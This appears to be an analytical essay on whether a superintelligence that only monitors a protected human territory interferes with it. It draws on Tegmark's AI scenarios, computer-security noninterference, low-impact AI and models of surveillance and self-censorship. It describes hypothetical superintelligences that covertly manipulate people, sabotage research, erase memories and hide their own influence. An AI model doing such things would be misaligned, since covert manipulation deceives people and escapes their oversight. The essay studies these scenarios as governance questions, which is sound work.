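# Does a superintelligence that only watches a protected human domain interfere with it?

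## The case of a watcher that does not act

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Writers who ask how people could go on living beside one have repeatedly suggested setting aside a *protected human domain*, a territory, institution or area of life that people govern themselves and that the superintelligence has agreed to leave alone. The superintelligence's commitment not to alter what happens there is a *non-interference guarantee*.

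Such a guarantee tends to require people inside the domain to promise not to build a second superintelligence, which could endanger them, the world outside or the first machine. Checking that they keep the promise means watching them, and people who know they are being watched may behave differently. A superintelligence could therefore change the domain just by watching it, even if it never acted there.

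Nobody has observed a superintelligence that only watches a protected human domain. The available evidence comes from governments that read their citizens' communications, experiments in which people knew they were being watched, and inspectors who check arms treaties. None of it concerns a superintelligence, so how far it applies is a separate question for each finding.

### Ten million people and two promises

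Suppose ten million people live in a territory with its own parliament, courts, universities and newspapers, and a superintelligence runs much of the world outside. Under an agreement between them, the people have promised not to build a rival superintelligence, and the superintelligence has promised not to interfere in the territory. It does not trade, vote, advise, persuade, police or rescue anyone there. To check that the people are keeping their promise, it reads everything they send one another and the output of every sensor they have, from street cameras to electricity meters. It reads copies, so it does not delay the messages or slow the meters. Everyone in the territory knows about the reading, because the agreement provides for it. If the superintelligence finds a rival under construction, the agreement allows it to stop that one project. Nobody has begun one in the years since the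 agreement was signed, and the superintelligence has done nothing in the territory except read.

The example permits the superintelligence to stop a rival because checking for one would be pointless if nothing could follow from it. The superintelligence has never used this permission, so actual enforcement cannot explain any change in the territory's life since the signing.

The superintelligence can check the people's promise more easily than they can check its promise, because it can see nearly everything they do. The people cannot see into the superintelligence, and they would have trouble noticing a breach by something so much cleverer than they are.

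The superintelligence in the example engages in *passive observation*: it collects information about the domain without acting on anyone or anything in it. Installing a new camera on somebody's roof would not be passive, and neither would calling an engineer in for questions. "Passive" describes only what the watcher does to the domain, not how people respond. *Verification* is observation meant to establish whether the parties are keeping an agreement. The superintelligence is verifying when it reads an order for fifty thousand computer chips, but only observing when it reads a couple's messages about their divorce, which tell it nothing about rival superintelligences. A watcher that reads everything does both, and often cannot tell which it is doing until it has read the message.

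Suppose an engineer in the territory plans to fill a disused cannery with chips and train a forbidden system there, but drops the plan because she expects the electricity meter readings to expose it. This is *deterrence*, in which someone gives up prohibited conduct because they believe they are, or may be, under observation or facing punishment. Verification is meant to produce this effect. Now suppose a lecturer in the same town plans an evening course on how machine-learning systems work, which the agreement permits. He teaches bridge design instead because he worries that his reading list and his students' names will look like the beginnings of a project. This is a *chilling effect*, in which someone gives up lawful or permitted conduct for the same reason.

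The engineer and the lecturer considered the same watcher and drew the same kind of conclusion. Only the content of the agreement separates the two cases, so a count of abandoned plans would not distinguish them. Deterring the engineer without discouraging the lecturer requires a way to reassure only the lecturer.

### Where the arrangement has appeared before

Several parts of the example have a precedent in *Life 3.0*, a popular book by the physicist Tegmark (2017). *Life 3.0* describes twelve worlds that might follow the arrival of advanced AI, or the failure to build it. The closest to the example has a "gatekeeper", a superintelligence whose only goal is to stop anyone from building a second one, and which meddles no more than that requires. Because it is indifferent to everything else, it would not stop people from causing great suffering or going extinct.

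Tegmark's gatekeeper uses the "least intrusive and disruptive surveillance technology possible" to look for attempts to build a rival. So he grants that watching can intrude, and he wants the intrusion kept low. He doesn't say how low it could be, and a machine searching for a hidden research programme might have to look almost everywhere. Short descriptions of the idea can easily leave out the surveillance. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, repeats the one-line version from Tegmark's own table, which includes the goal of minimal interference but doesn't mention watching. A reader who saw only that line could easily suppose that a gatekeeper does nothing until somebody breaks the rule.

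It does a good deal before then. Tegmark suggests it might start by spreading ideas in the culture that praise human self-determination and the avoidance of superintelligence. If researchers went ahead regardless, it could discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage their work, perhaps by using nanotechnology to erase their memories of the progress they had made. Spreading those ideas would be enough to break the guarantee in the running example, because it alters what people think in order to alter what they do. Erasing memories raises a different problem, because people who knew the watcher could do this would have no reason to take a year without apparent interference as proof that it had left them alone.

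Tegmark's protector god goes further in both watching and acting. It monitors all human activity closely and makes small, unnoticeable corrections, such as giving a dictator a fatal stroke, preventing an accidental nuclear war, or giving a sleeping inventor a good idea. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. To stay hidden, it lets some preventable suffering happen, much as the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park acted on only part of what they knew about German submarine attacks so as not to reveal that they could read the signals. The scenario assumes that watching does no harm to people who are unaware of it. Tegmark explains people's greater happiness under this arrangement by the freedom they *perceive*, and he lists as one drawback that the AI may have to hold back human technology to avoid detection. This extreme case is useful because it separates being watched from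 knowing about it, whereas people in the running example know they are watched.

A watcher can deter people only if they know it is there. A hidden watcher would never trouble the lecturer, but it also couldn't deter the engineer, so it would have to wait until she had started and then stop her.

The territory resembles the human-only zones in another of Tegmark's worlds, the libertarian utopia. In that world, many competing superintelligences live in enormous machine zones, most of which they own, and respect a single rule, the protection of private property. Groups of people have together forbidden the sale of their land to non-humans and banned from it any machine with human-level general intelligence or above. They live much as people do today, only richer and healthier. Tegmark doesn't describe anyone checking the ban, from inside or outside. He worries that superintelligences could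 keep to the letter of property law and still talk people into selling, or into campaigning for the right to sell, and that even a committed opponent of the machines might give up some land to save a sick child. This is a good reason for the guarantee in the running example to exclude persuasion as well as force.

In another of Tegmark's twelve worlds, that of the benevolent dictator, everyone wears a bracelet that lets a superintelligence watch, sedate, punish or execute them, and most people approve. Some would like humans to have more say over their society, but Tegmark writes that they keep this to themselves because they know that challenging the machine would be suicidal. None of the rules he lists forbids anyone to voice such a wish, so their silence is a chilling effect, though he was not discussing that subject. The effect is easy to explain here because this watcher punishes people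 all the time, whereas the ten million people in the running example have never seen theirs act.

Some years earlier, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed something similar to the protector god, except that it did not hide. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued for a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, built to protect people from their own technology. It would hold off the Singularity, the point at which AI-driven progress runs beyond human control or understanding, until people had worked out what kind they wanted. After at most 200 years, the Nanny would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI. It would act as well as watch, since it would command a huge force of robots and be connected to surveillance systems worldwide, both online and in the physical world. Goertzel returned to the idea in a journal paper, *Should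 Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, which also includes surveillance powers in the basic description and allows for a version that prevents the Singularity permanently.

Goertzel's proposal needs the surveillance because he assumes that people will become less and less able to monitor dangerous technology themselves. The only complaint about surveillance he reports hearing is that the technology would be too hard to build, and he replies that it is advancing quickly. He does not discuss how living under surveillance would affect people's conduct. He comes closest when he accepts the complaint that the whole scheme is odious, adding that government is also odious and apparently necessary. He does include a safeguard that could matter here, a strong inhibition against actions whose results a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance. A non-interference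 guarantee would have to settle whether reading everybody's mail counts as an action with a result in that sense.

*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a more recent forum post, comes closer to the running example than either the gatekeeper or the Nanny. It addresses anyone who might let AI systems improve themselves without limit ("fooming" is slang for this). The post asks that every living person have the option of moving to a galaxy where artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, is forbidden forever, apart from AGI that does "some minimal stuff sufficient to enforce this AI ban". If the inhabitants turned to fascism, or were about to wipe themselves out with an engineered disease, nobody would intervene. The author doubts that any runaway process would honour the request, and makes it mainly to get people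 to think concretely about how much they would be asking of such a process.

Monitoring has to be part of that minimum, since nobody can enforce a ban without finding out who breaks it. The author expects that the enforcing AI would plausibly need to stay more capable than humanity forever. It would also have to make many subtle decisions about what the ban covers, such as whether people may gradually add technological parts to their brains until those parts do most of the thinking, or copy a human mind into a computer. A surgeon or programmer doing borderline work could not be sure in advance whether the watcher would allow it, and would have some reason to avoid anything the ban might cover.

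*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* argues for such a galaxy partly because the mere presence of highly capable AI, even benign AI, would change the setting of human life so much that it could easily break what people value. This argument is in tension with the proposal, because the enforcer would also be present. The post concedes this and asks only that the AI have no involvement in human life beyond the ban. If people know that the enforcer is watching, it is hard to see why its presence would be harmless when the presence of other benign AI is not.

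Two further posts describe a human preserve without mentioning a watcher. *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes walling off the Earth or the Solar System for people, so that they can think about the rest of the universe without fearing for their own survival. It argues that this would set aside only one star system out of perhaps a septillion, and it mentions no machinery besides the wall. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, in circulation by September 2025, forecasts that superintelligent AIs will keep almost all the resources in reach and leave humanity comfortable and well governed with only a sliver. It argues that this need not be coercion, since people obey the laws of physics in every detail and physics does not coerce their will. The comparison fits a power that only sets limits much better than one that reads people's letters, because people may reword a letter on account of a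 reader but not on account of gravity.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for states, offers a model for the people's half of the bargain. It leaves enforcement to governments, which may use narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort against a state that develops superintelligence but must stop once the threat has gone. The treaty treats deterrence as core and calls for the consequences to be spelled out, on the ground that clear incentives make the agreement work better. This reverses the case of the protector god, since here everybody is supposed to know. The running example follows the treaty on this point, but with a superintelligence in place of the governments.

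### Three questions inside one

These scenarios aren't evidence about how being watched affects people, because they either assume an answer or leave the question out. A proper argument about it has to separate three questions that the phrase "only watching" combines.

Whether the watching changes what people do is a question of fact, and the extent of the change matters as much as whether there is one. The lecturer who gave up his course may be one of a handful among ten million people, or every teacher in the territory may have a similar story. He may go back to the course after a few uneventful years, or never. A change in behavior would not by itself show that anything had gone wrong, because the engineer's change of plan was the purpose of the watching.

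Suppose the ten million people being watched don't mind and carry on exactly as before. No measurement could then settle whether the superintelligence has kept its promise not to interfere, because the dispute would be about whether that promise covers watching. Some political philosophers hold that people can be unfree under a power that nobody ever uses against them, a condition they call domination. On their view, people's indifference to being watched does little to show that they are free.

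Whether the guarantee should restrict the watching is separate from the other two questions. Someone could answer no to both of those and still want a restriction, for instance because they worry about what the superintelligence might do in fifty years with records it had gathered harmlessly. Someone else could find that watching changes a great deal, call it interference, and still accept it because the alternative is a rival superintelligence. An *observation limit* is a rule on what the superintelligence may sense, infer, keep or use. Such a limit also reduces what the superintelligence can detect. If it may read the meters but not the letters, the lecturer has less to fear, but it will miss a project that shows up only in letters.

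## How watching can cause anything: belief, later action and the choice of comparison

The best argument that the watching is harmless is that the superintelligence reads copies, so information leaves the territory but nothing comes back. If the reading had never happened and everything else had stayed the same, people would find the same letters in their inboxes, so it is hard to name anything the superintelligence has done to them.

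### Noninterference in computer security

Computer scientists have an exact version of this argument. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined noninterference, which holds when nothing that one group of users does on a shared computer affects what another group sees. It was used mainly for secrecy. If the actions of users with high clearance don't affect what ordinary users see, ordinary users cannot learn anything about those actions.

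Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets the definition out step by step. The computer is always in some state. A user performs an action, which may change the state, and gets an output back. A policy lists which groups of users may influence which others. To check that group H has no influence on group L, take any sequence of actions by all the users and run the computer through it. Then have someone in L perform one more action, and note the output. Now go back to the start, strike out everything H did, run the computer through what is left, and have the same person perform the same final action. H does not interfere with L if the two outputs match for every possible sequence and every final action. In Rushby's notation:

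test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a)

Here α is the sequence, a is the final action, and dom(a) is the group of the person who performs it. The purge operation removes the actions of every group that the policy forbids from influencing that person's group.

Suppose the superintelligence is in H and the ten million people are in L. A baker emails an order for flour, the superintelligence reads the order, a clerk switches on a heater, the superintelligence reads the meter, and the baker opens her inbox. Without the two readings, her inbox would still hold the same confirmation from the mill. Reading never alters a message or a meter, so the same is true of every other sequence, and a superintelligence that can only read passes the test. Ryan points out in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* that the property is asymmetrical, since it doesn't limit what flows from L to H. Armed forces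 generally want this, so that an officer with a high clearance can read unclassified files but no secrets leak to people with lower clearances.

Perfectly one-way communication is rare even in machines. Ryan mentions the NRL Pump, a device designed to pass information in one direction only. It still needs a few regulating signals in the other direction to keep its memory from overflowing. A superintelligence that copied all of a territory's traffic might likewise slow the network a little, but this is a small flaw that good engineering could make smaller.

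A larger difficulty comes from the words "every possible sequence". Ryan stresses that noninterference is a property of everything the system could do, so nobody can establish it by looking at histories one at a time. In the running example, the agreement lets the superintelligence stop a rival, so there is a possible history in which it reads about the engineer's cannery and shuts the project down. If we remove its actions from that history, the project goes ahead. The arrangement therefore fails the test, even though the superintelligence has done nothing but read in all these years.

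Rushby's report is mainly about policies that let one group influence another only through a named intermediary, and such policies could cover this case. In his leading example, messages may pass from the private side of a device to a public network only through an encryption unit, except for the address headers, which bypass it. A non-interference guarantee could take the same form, so that nothing the superintelligence reads could affect the territory except through an order to stop a rival. Rushby adds that specifying what the intermediaries must do is a separate problem. For the territory, that would mean settling what counts as a rival and how much force the superintelligence may use to stop one.

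The test also misses the effect of watching on the lecturer. It removes the superintelligence's actions but keeps everyone else's, including his course on bridge design, which he would not have taught if nobody had been reading his mail. The definition takes what people do as given and compares only what they get back. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists among the paper's implicit assumptions that users can get information only through the system's outputs, but the lecturer got his information from the text of the agreement. The slides also warn that the model may be hard to apply to real systems, and a territory of ten million people is much less orderly than a computer.

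A pass does guarantee that nobody can tell from an inbox or a meter whether the superintelligence is reading today. People can still guess that it is, and if they are wrong, they will find nothing in their inboxes to show it.

### Belief and later action

The causes are easier to follow as a graph, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. One arrow runs from the reading to a record of what the superintelligence learned, and another to any signs of the reading that people come across, such as a leaked document or a camera on a pole. No arrow runs directly from the reading to what people do.

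The signs of watching lead people to believe they are being watched, and that belief affects how they act, for reasons the next section explains. But people may also believe this because of a rumour, a government's bluff, or their knowledge of what a superintelligence could do.

The record affects people in the territory only if someone later acts on it, and that someone need not be the superintelligence. Suppose the superintelligence reads a shipyard's mail, learns that the shipyard is running out of cash, and tells a foreign bank. The bank calls in a loan, and three hundred people lose their jobs as a result, although the superintelligence did nothing inside the territory except watch.

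Without belief and later action, the reading changes nothing that matters. It still has some physical effect, as everything does. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, discuss an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because it serves him apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice, who wins. They would still call the AI's impact low, because many trifles could have swung such an election and they look for changes that someone could predict beforehand. By the same standard, a slight warming of the air around the superintelligence's computers does not count as an effect on the territory, even if it eventually changes the weather there.

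Whether the superintelligence watches and whether people believe it does are separate facts, so there are four combinations.

| | People believe it watches | People do not believe it watches |
|---|---|---|
| **It watches** | The engineer and the lecturer both change their plans. It can find anyone who goes ahead with a rival. | Nobody changes plans. Nothing else changes unless someone acts on what it learned. |
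| **It does not watch** | The engineer and the lecturer both change their plans. Nobody finds a rival if someone builds one anyway. | Nobody changes plans, and nobody finds a rival. |

Suppose that, in the territory where people believe in a watcher that isn't there, the superintelligence stopped reading five years ago and told no one. The lecturer has the same agreement on his shelf and sees the same newspapers, so he goes on teaching bridge design. The engineer goes on leaving the cannery empty. Neither of them can respond to a change they have no evidence of. A chilling effect can therefore occur without any watching, and a superintelligence that wanted to help the lecturer couldn't do so just by ceasing to read. It would also have to convince him that it had stopped, which is difficult when he can't look inside it.

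If a superintelligence reads in secret, nobody suspects it, and nobody ever acts on what it learns, the lecturer teaches his course and the territory goes on as it would have done. Real surveillance has come close to this. American programmes had been running for years before Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 changed what many people believed about them.

"Nobody ever acts" is a hard condition to meet, though, because the superintelligence runs much of the world outside the territory. Suppose it learns from farmers' letters that the territory's harvest will fail, and buys grain for its own purposes a month before the news is public. Its purchases raise prices, and people in the territory pay more for bread. To avoid this, it would have to make every decision, everywhere, as though it had not read the letters. A rule that covered only its actions inside the territory would not apply to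 the grain purchases or to the shipyard example.

### Why an inspector cannot stay hidden

Secret watching that nobody acts on may be harmless, but it is a poor way to verify an agreement. An agreement that provides for inspection has to mention it, so the watching would not be secret. Watching also cannot deter the engineer unless the engineer knows about it.

The superintelligence could leave its reading out of the agreement and rely on catching violators, but it would then have to act against those it caught. If it openly shuts down the cannery, people will ask how it knew. If it arranges a fire that looks like an accident, it is acting like Tegmark's protector god and is no longer only watching. Several such fires, all in buildings full of computer chips, would also expose it. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park could protect their secret by letting some attacks go ahead, but a superintelligence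 that fears a rival can hardly allow even an occasional violation.

Each year of reading without finding a rival also gives the superintelligence a reason to leave the territory alone for another year. Without that information, it might demand that no chips enter the territory, or close the universities' computing departments to be safe. So the record can affect what the superintelligence does even when it contains nothing incriminating, and in this case watching may prevent heavier interference. People who object to the reading need to consider what a superintelligence worried about rivals would do instead.

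An agreement might disclose that the superintelligence reads people's meters, while it secretly reads their letters too. Reading the letters would have no chilling effect until people found out. They would then have reason to doubt every other assurance they had received, and even a sincere promise to stop would do little to reassure them. The secrecy would delay the chilling effect and probably make it worse.

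In most realistic cases, therefore, an inspector watches people who know they are being watched. The designers of an agreement can still influence what those people believe about the watching. It is likely to affect a lecturer less if he is confident that only meters matter, and that a reading list never will, than if he assumes the worst about everything he writes.

### Compared with what?

Anyone who claims that watching has changed the territory is comparing the territory with some alternative situation, called the *baseline*. Whether the claim is true can depend on which baseline they choose.

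Armstrong and Levinstein ran into this while trying to design an AI that would do a useful task without changing the world much. They write its goal as U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for having an impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. To define R they take as their baseline the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. They imagine the starting signal passing along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that both outcomes are possible. One version of R then uses a list of millions or billions of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It is the largest difference that the AI's being on makes to the probability of any combination of values:

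R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

For the territory, V might include the number of evening courses on machine learning, the average length of a private letter and each party's share of the vote. By this measure, the superintelligence in the running example has a very large impact even if it never reads a letter. People know it exists, have signed an agreement because of it and have banned a line of research.

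Armstrong and Levinstein anticipate this problem. They suggest sealing their AI in a box, mainly to hide whether it is on, so that any visible effect must come from its decisions rather than its existence. They also worry that the mere news that the AI had done something could spread and affect economic policy, philosophy and the later development of AI. A superintelligence that is party to a public agreement can't be hidden this way, because people already know it exists.

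Armstrong and Levinstein propose a remedy for an AI that has to send people a message. The designers leave the message out of the penalty by comparing two worlds that both contain it, one where the AI wrote it and one where it came from another source, such as a random generator. In the territory, the message would be the announcement that a superintelligence will read everyone's mail. The designers would then compare a territory that has the announcement and a watcher with one that has the same announcement but no watcher. The lecturer teaches bridge design in both, and the measured impact of the reading, apart from any enforcement, drops to almost nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that leaving a message out of the penalty does not make it safe, and in this case the lecturer lost his course because of the announcement.

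The verdict can vary widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the watched territory offers 400 evening courses on machine learning a year, all permitted.

| Baseline | Courses a year in the baseline | Apparent effect of watching |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence exists | 1,000 | 600 fewer |
| A superintelligence exists, does not watch, and says nothing about it | 450 | 50 fewer |
| A superintelligence exists, promises not to watch, and most people believe it | 800 | 400 fewer |

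A defender of the watching could cite the figure of 50 and an opponent the figure of 600, and both would have the arithmetic right. The higher figure includes every effect of having a superintelligence nearby. The lower figure is low because people who have heard nothing from a superintelligence will mostly assume that it is watching, so the baseline already includes much of the chilling effect.

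The promise not to watch is the most useful comparison for judging a non-interference guarantee, because the superintelligence could make that promise but could not offer never to have existed. The world without it may also be an unsteady baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal failed, the AI's designers would probably try to turn it on again, and people with no superintelligence outside their borders might well build one themselves. But the comparison with a promise is incomplete until someone specifies how the ban on rivals would be enforced without inspection. If the alternative to reading letters is a blockade on computer chips, there may be fewer than 400 courses.

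Comparing real territories would be riskier still. A superintelligence might choose to watch the places that already had the most machine-learning courses. Those places could then show more courses than the unwatched ones even if watching discouraged them. Armstrong and Levinstein note more generally in a footnote that their formula uses ordinary conditional probability, and that isolating causal consequences may need a different kind of comparison. Researchers have not settled these matters. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this line of work, concludes that many problems in defining low impact remain unsolved, apart from the problem of building a machine that has it.

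### When the reading itself is the breach

Noninterference and low impact both concern differences in people's lives. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has proposed an account of boundaries in which information that leaves a system also matters. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he divides the world into the inside of a living system, its boundary and its environment. He means this division to apply to anything from a cell to a country. The system perceives through the passive part of its boundary and acts through the active part. In the territory, private letters and plans belong to the inside, incoming news to the passive boundary, and published newspapers and exported goods to the active boundary.

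Critch then defines two kinds of leak, neither of which occurs across a perfect boundary. *Infiltration* is the information that the environment carries about what the system will do next, beyond what the system's own inside and boundary already provide. *Exfiltration* is the information that the inside carries about what the environment and the passive boundary will do next, beyond what the boundary and environment already provide. He measures both in bits, as conditional mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another when certain facts are already known.

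A superintelligence that reads the territory's exported newspapers causes no exfiltration, because the people sent those newspapers out through the active boundary. Copying a private letter does cause exfiltration, because the superintelligence's next state then depends on something the people kept inside. A secret reader that never acts would score zero for infiltration and very high for exfiltration. It would also pass the noninterference test and have almost no impact by Armstrong and Levinstein's measure.

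The lecturer's change of plan isn't infiltration either, because infiltration would require the outside world to influence him by a route that bypassed his perceptions. He learned of the agreement by reading about it, thought about it and made a decision. So Critch's measures can register the reading of the lecturer's mail, but the loss of his course has to be counted separately.

*«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, 2022) lists encroaching on someone's privacy among the ways an AI might go too far, along with encroaching on their autonomy and freedom. When discussing how to confine an AI, Critch also recommends defining boundaries by information flow instead of preferences, partly because several observers can check a flow of information more easily than what somebody wants. If a guarantee followed that advice, the superintelligence could not defend watching people simply by showing that they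 didn't mind.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a simplified account of Critch's first post on the definition, instead calls only infiltration a violation and treats exfiltration as a question of privacy and mind-reading. A watcher that only reads would violate nothing under that rule. But the account also notes that you would probably take evasive action if you thought someone might be able to predict you well and didn't want them to. The lecturer did much the same when he rewrote his timetable.

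Critch does not regard every crossing as a violation. In his example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey free to decide whether to open up, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. The territory's parliament likewise decided to admit an inspector. On this view, the open reading may be legitimate even though it frightens the lecturer, and secret reading is a violation even if it frightens nobody.

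It is less clear whose decision counts. Individuals, like countries, have boundaries in Critch's sense, and the couple whose divorce the superintelligence read about may have voted against the agreement, or been too young to vote when parliament signed it. We could not determine whether parliament was entitled to consent on their behalf by measuring how many bits leave their letters.

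## Why people change their conduct when watched

A lecturer might stop teaching machine learning because he believes that a superintelligence reads his mail. The belief alone doesn't explain his decision, since he also believes that the postman sees his envelopes, and that has never affected his teaching. He might fear that the superintelligence will punish him or mistake him for a violator, or he might simply dislike drawing its attention, even if nothing came of it. A watcher that has never punished anyone should affect him differently in each case.

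### Fear of punishment

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, built a mathematical model of people who weigh what they want to express against the risk of punishment. An authority, which could be a government, an employer or a social media company, rules a population. Each person wants to express some amount of dissent, δ, between 0 and 1, and chooses an amount to express, a, which can be anything from 0 up to δ. The authority sees the act with probability

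ν + (1 − ν)a

where ν is its level of surveillance. Bolder acts are easier to notice, so an authority with no surveillance at all still sees an act of 0.5 half the time. It punishes only the acts that it sees and that exceed its tolerance, τ. Under *uniform* punishment, every such act costs the person the same amount, the severity ψ. A person's boldness, β, measures how much they value acting as they wish compared with avoiding punishment. Their payoff is β(1 − δ + a), minus any punishment.

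Someone who wants to go beyond the tolerance has two sensible options. They can cut back to τ, where they are safe, or do everything they wanted. Anything in between risks the full punishment for part of the benefit. Going all the way gains them β(δ − τ) and costs them, on average, ψ(ν + (1 − ν)δ). If β is greater than (1 − ν)ψ, the gain exceeds the cost for anyone whose δ is above the threshold

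d = (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

If β is smaller than that, nobody goes beyond the tolerance. Otherwise, people who want no more than τ comply and give up nothing, those who want between τ and d censor themselves, and those who want more than d defy the authority. With a boldness of 2, a tolerance of 0.2 and a severity of 1, the thresholds are as follows.

| Surveillance, ν | Threshold, d | Who self-censors | Average punishment for someone who acts at 0.5 |
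|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | People who want between 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | People who want between 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.7 | People who want between 0.2 and 0.7 | 1 |

A person who wants 0.5 gains 0.6 by acting freely, so she defies the authority when it has no surveillance and holds back in the other two cases.

The model concerns dissent, but it also applies to any conduct that an authority dislikes by degrees. In the territory, δ could measure how close someone's plans come to building a rival superintelligence. A superintelligence that reads everything has a ν of about 1, so the threshold simplifies to τ + ψ/β. With the numbers above, people who want more than 0.7 go ahead even though they are certain to be seen. Watching would then deter only the less determined builders. The most determined, who presumably worry the superintelligence most, would continue until it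 stopped them. A harsher penalty could deter them too. Daymude and colleagues show that people defy the authority only if their boldness exceeds ψ/(1 − τ), so in this example a severity of 1.6 deters everyone.

If the severity falls to zero, the threshold equals the tolerance, and no one falls between the two. This is a limiting case, because the model requires some severity. People who feared only punishment and knew the watcher would never punish them would do as they pleased, however much it saw.

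People would have to know that the superintelligence never punishes, though. The results also hold when people work from rough estimates of the authority's tolerance, severity and surveillance, and an estimate of severity can include a small chance of something terrible. Suppose people think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the superintelligence would punish a violation, with a severity of 40. The average severity is then 2, which is enough to deter everyone with a boldness of 2. If people have no idea what a watcher would do to them, it could frighten them more than a police force that hands out fines every day, even if it never punishes anyone.

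The pattern can reverse when punishment is *proportional*, so that it grows with the distance between the act and the tolerance. With the same boldness, tolerance and severity, nobody self-censors at any level of surveillance, because small infractions are punished so lightly. If severity rises to 3 and surveillance is 0.5, people who want up to about 0.27 do all they want and everyone who wants more cuts back to about 0.27, so the moderates now defy the authority while the extremists hold back. The agreement in the running example may be closer to this version, since a builder loses whatever she put into a project if the superintelligence stops it, and she has more to lose on a bigger project.

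### What a clean record proves

The superintelligence has punished nobody since the agreement began. This could mean that people have little to fear from it, or that they fear it too much to dissent. Daymude and colleagues prove that, in their model, for any population there is a policy that ends dissent altogether. Under that policy, the authority tolerates no dissent, sees everything, and threatens a punishment so severe that even the boldest person won't risk it. If people believe the threat, they all censor themselves and the authority never has to carry it out. Its record is then the same as that of an authority that would never hurt anyone, and a historian would have to find out what people had given up to tell the two apart.

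In another simulation, an authority begins with moderate policies and adjusts them by trial and error, keeping any small change that lowers the combined burden of dissent and punishment. In one run with 100,000 people, it first relaxed its policies until it allowed all dissent, after about 250 rounds, because punishing most of the population would have been too great a burden. It then lowered its tolerance step by step while raising surveillance and severity. People reduced their dissent a little at a time to stay within the limit, and by round 5,000 almost nobody dissented. In populations that were bold enough on average and had moderate amounts of dissent to express, the authority almost never reached such a policy and eventually tolerated nearly all dissent.

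Boldness protects people in these simulations because punishing them uses up the authority's resources. A superintelligence might be able to stop ten thousand projects as easily as one, so boldness could protect people much less in the territory. A non-interference guarantee would rule out this kind of gradual tightening, but it would reassure only people who trusted it.

People can still learn something from a lack of interventions if somebody does things the superintelligence might stop. Suppose 400 evening courses on machine learning run every year for five years, and the superintelligence stops none of them. If all 2,000 courses faced the same independent risk of being stopped, the lecturer could be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below about 0.15 per cent, because a higher risk would probably have led to at least one stoppage. But the courses that still run may be the tamest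 ones, and he would have learned more from the daring courses that nobody teaches. He also can't learn from this record what would happen to the engineer, because nobody has tried to build a rival.

The legal scholar Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, doubts that people make calculations like these. He points to research on criminal punishment which found that potential offenders often don't know the law, don't expect to lose more than they gain by breaking it, and don't choose by rational self-interest. One review he cites put the effects of deterrence at "modest to negligible". If that held in the territory, it would weaken verification, since the superintelligence relies on the same calculation to deter the engineer.

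However, this research probably doesn't apply well here. In a territory with one famous prohibition, on building a superintelligence, and a watcher that sees nearly everything, people are much less likely to be unaware of the law or to hope to escape detection. Some people would still act on impulse, but building a superintelligence usually takes planning.

### Fear of being taken for a violator

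In the self-censorship model, people do as they like if their conduct falls below the tolerance. The agreement permits the lecturer's course, so the model can explain his decision only if he is wrong about the tolerance. Suppose his course counts as 0.3 and the agreement allows anything up to 0.4, but he thinks the tolerance may be 0.2. With a boldness of 2, an expected severity of 1 and a reader that sees everything, his threshold for defiance is 0.7. His course falls short of that, so he cuts back to 0.2 and teaches bridge design.

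The standard legal theory of chilling effects is about people in the lecturer's position. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, considered people who know their conduct is lawful but fear that a court will mistakenly decide otherwise. Because courts do make mistakes, a rational person has to allow for the chance of being punished for something lawful. Schauer distinguished this from the "benign deterrence" of unlawful acts, much as this account distinguishes the lecturer from the engineer. He regarded the theory as a branch of decision theory, the study of how people should choose under uncertainty.

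A well-known example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 US Supreme Court case. Alabama's libel law in effect required critics of public officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan reasoned that critics would withhold even true claims because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying. They would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than the law required.

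A critic in Alabama had to worry about the court's judgement and the cost of a defence. Other people have to worry that a rule is too vague for them to know what it covers. People in the territory face similar problems. They may not know what counts as a rival superintelligence, and the superintelligence may misread what they are doing. Because a superintelligence that only watches will never call the lecturer in for questioning, he doesn't have to pay for a lawyer, but he also never gets to explain himself.

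Even rare misreading could mean that most of the people flagged are innocent. Suppose ten of the ten million people are violators, and the superintelligence wrongly flags 1 innocent person in 10,000. It then flags about 1,000 innocent people, so even if it also finds all ten violators, only about one in a hundred of the people it flags is guilty. If the false-alarm rate is 1 in 100 million, the expected number of innocent people flagged falls to about 0.1, and almost everyone it flags is guilty.

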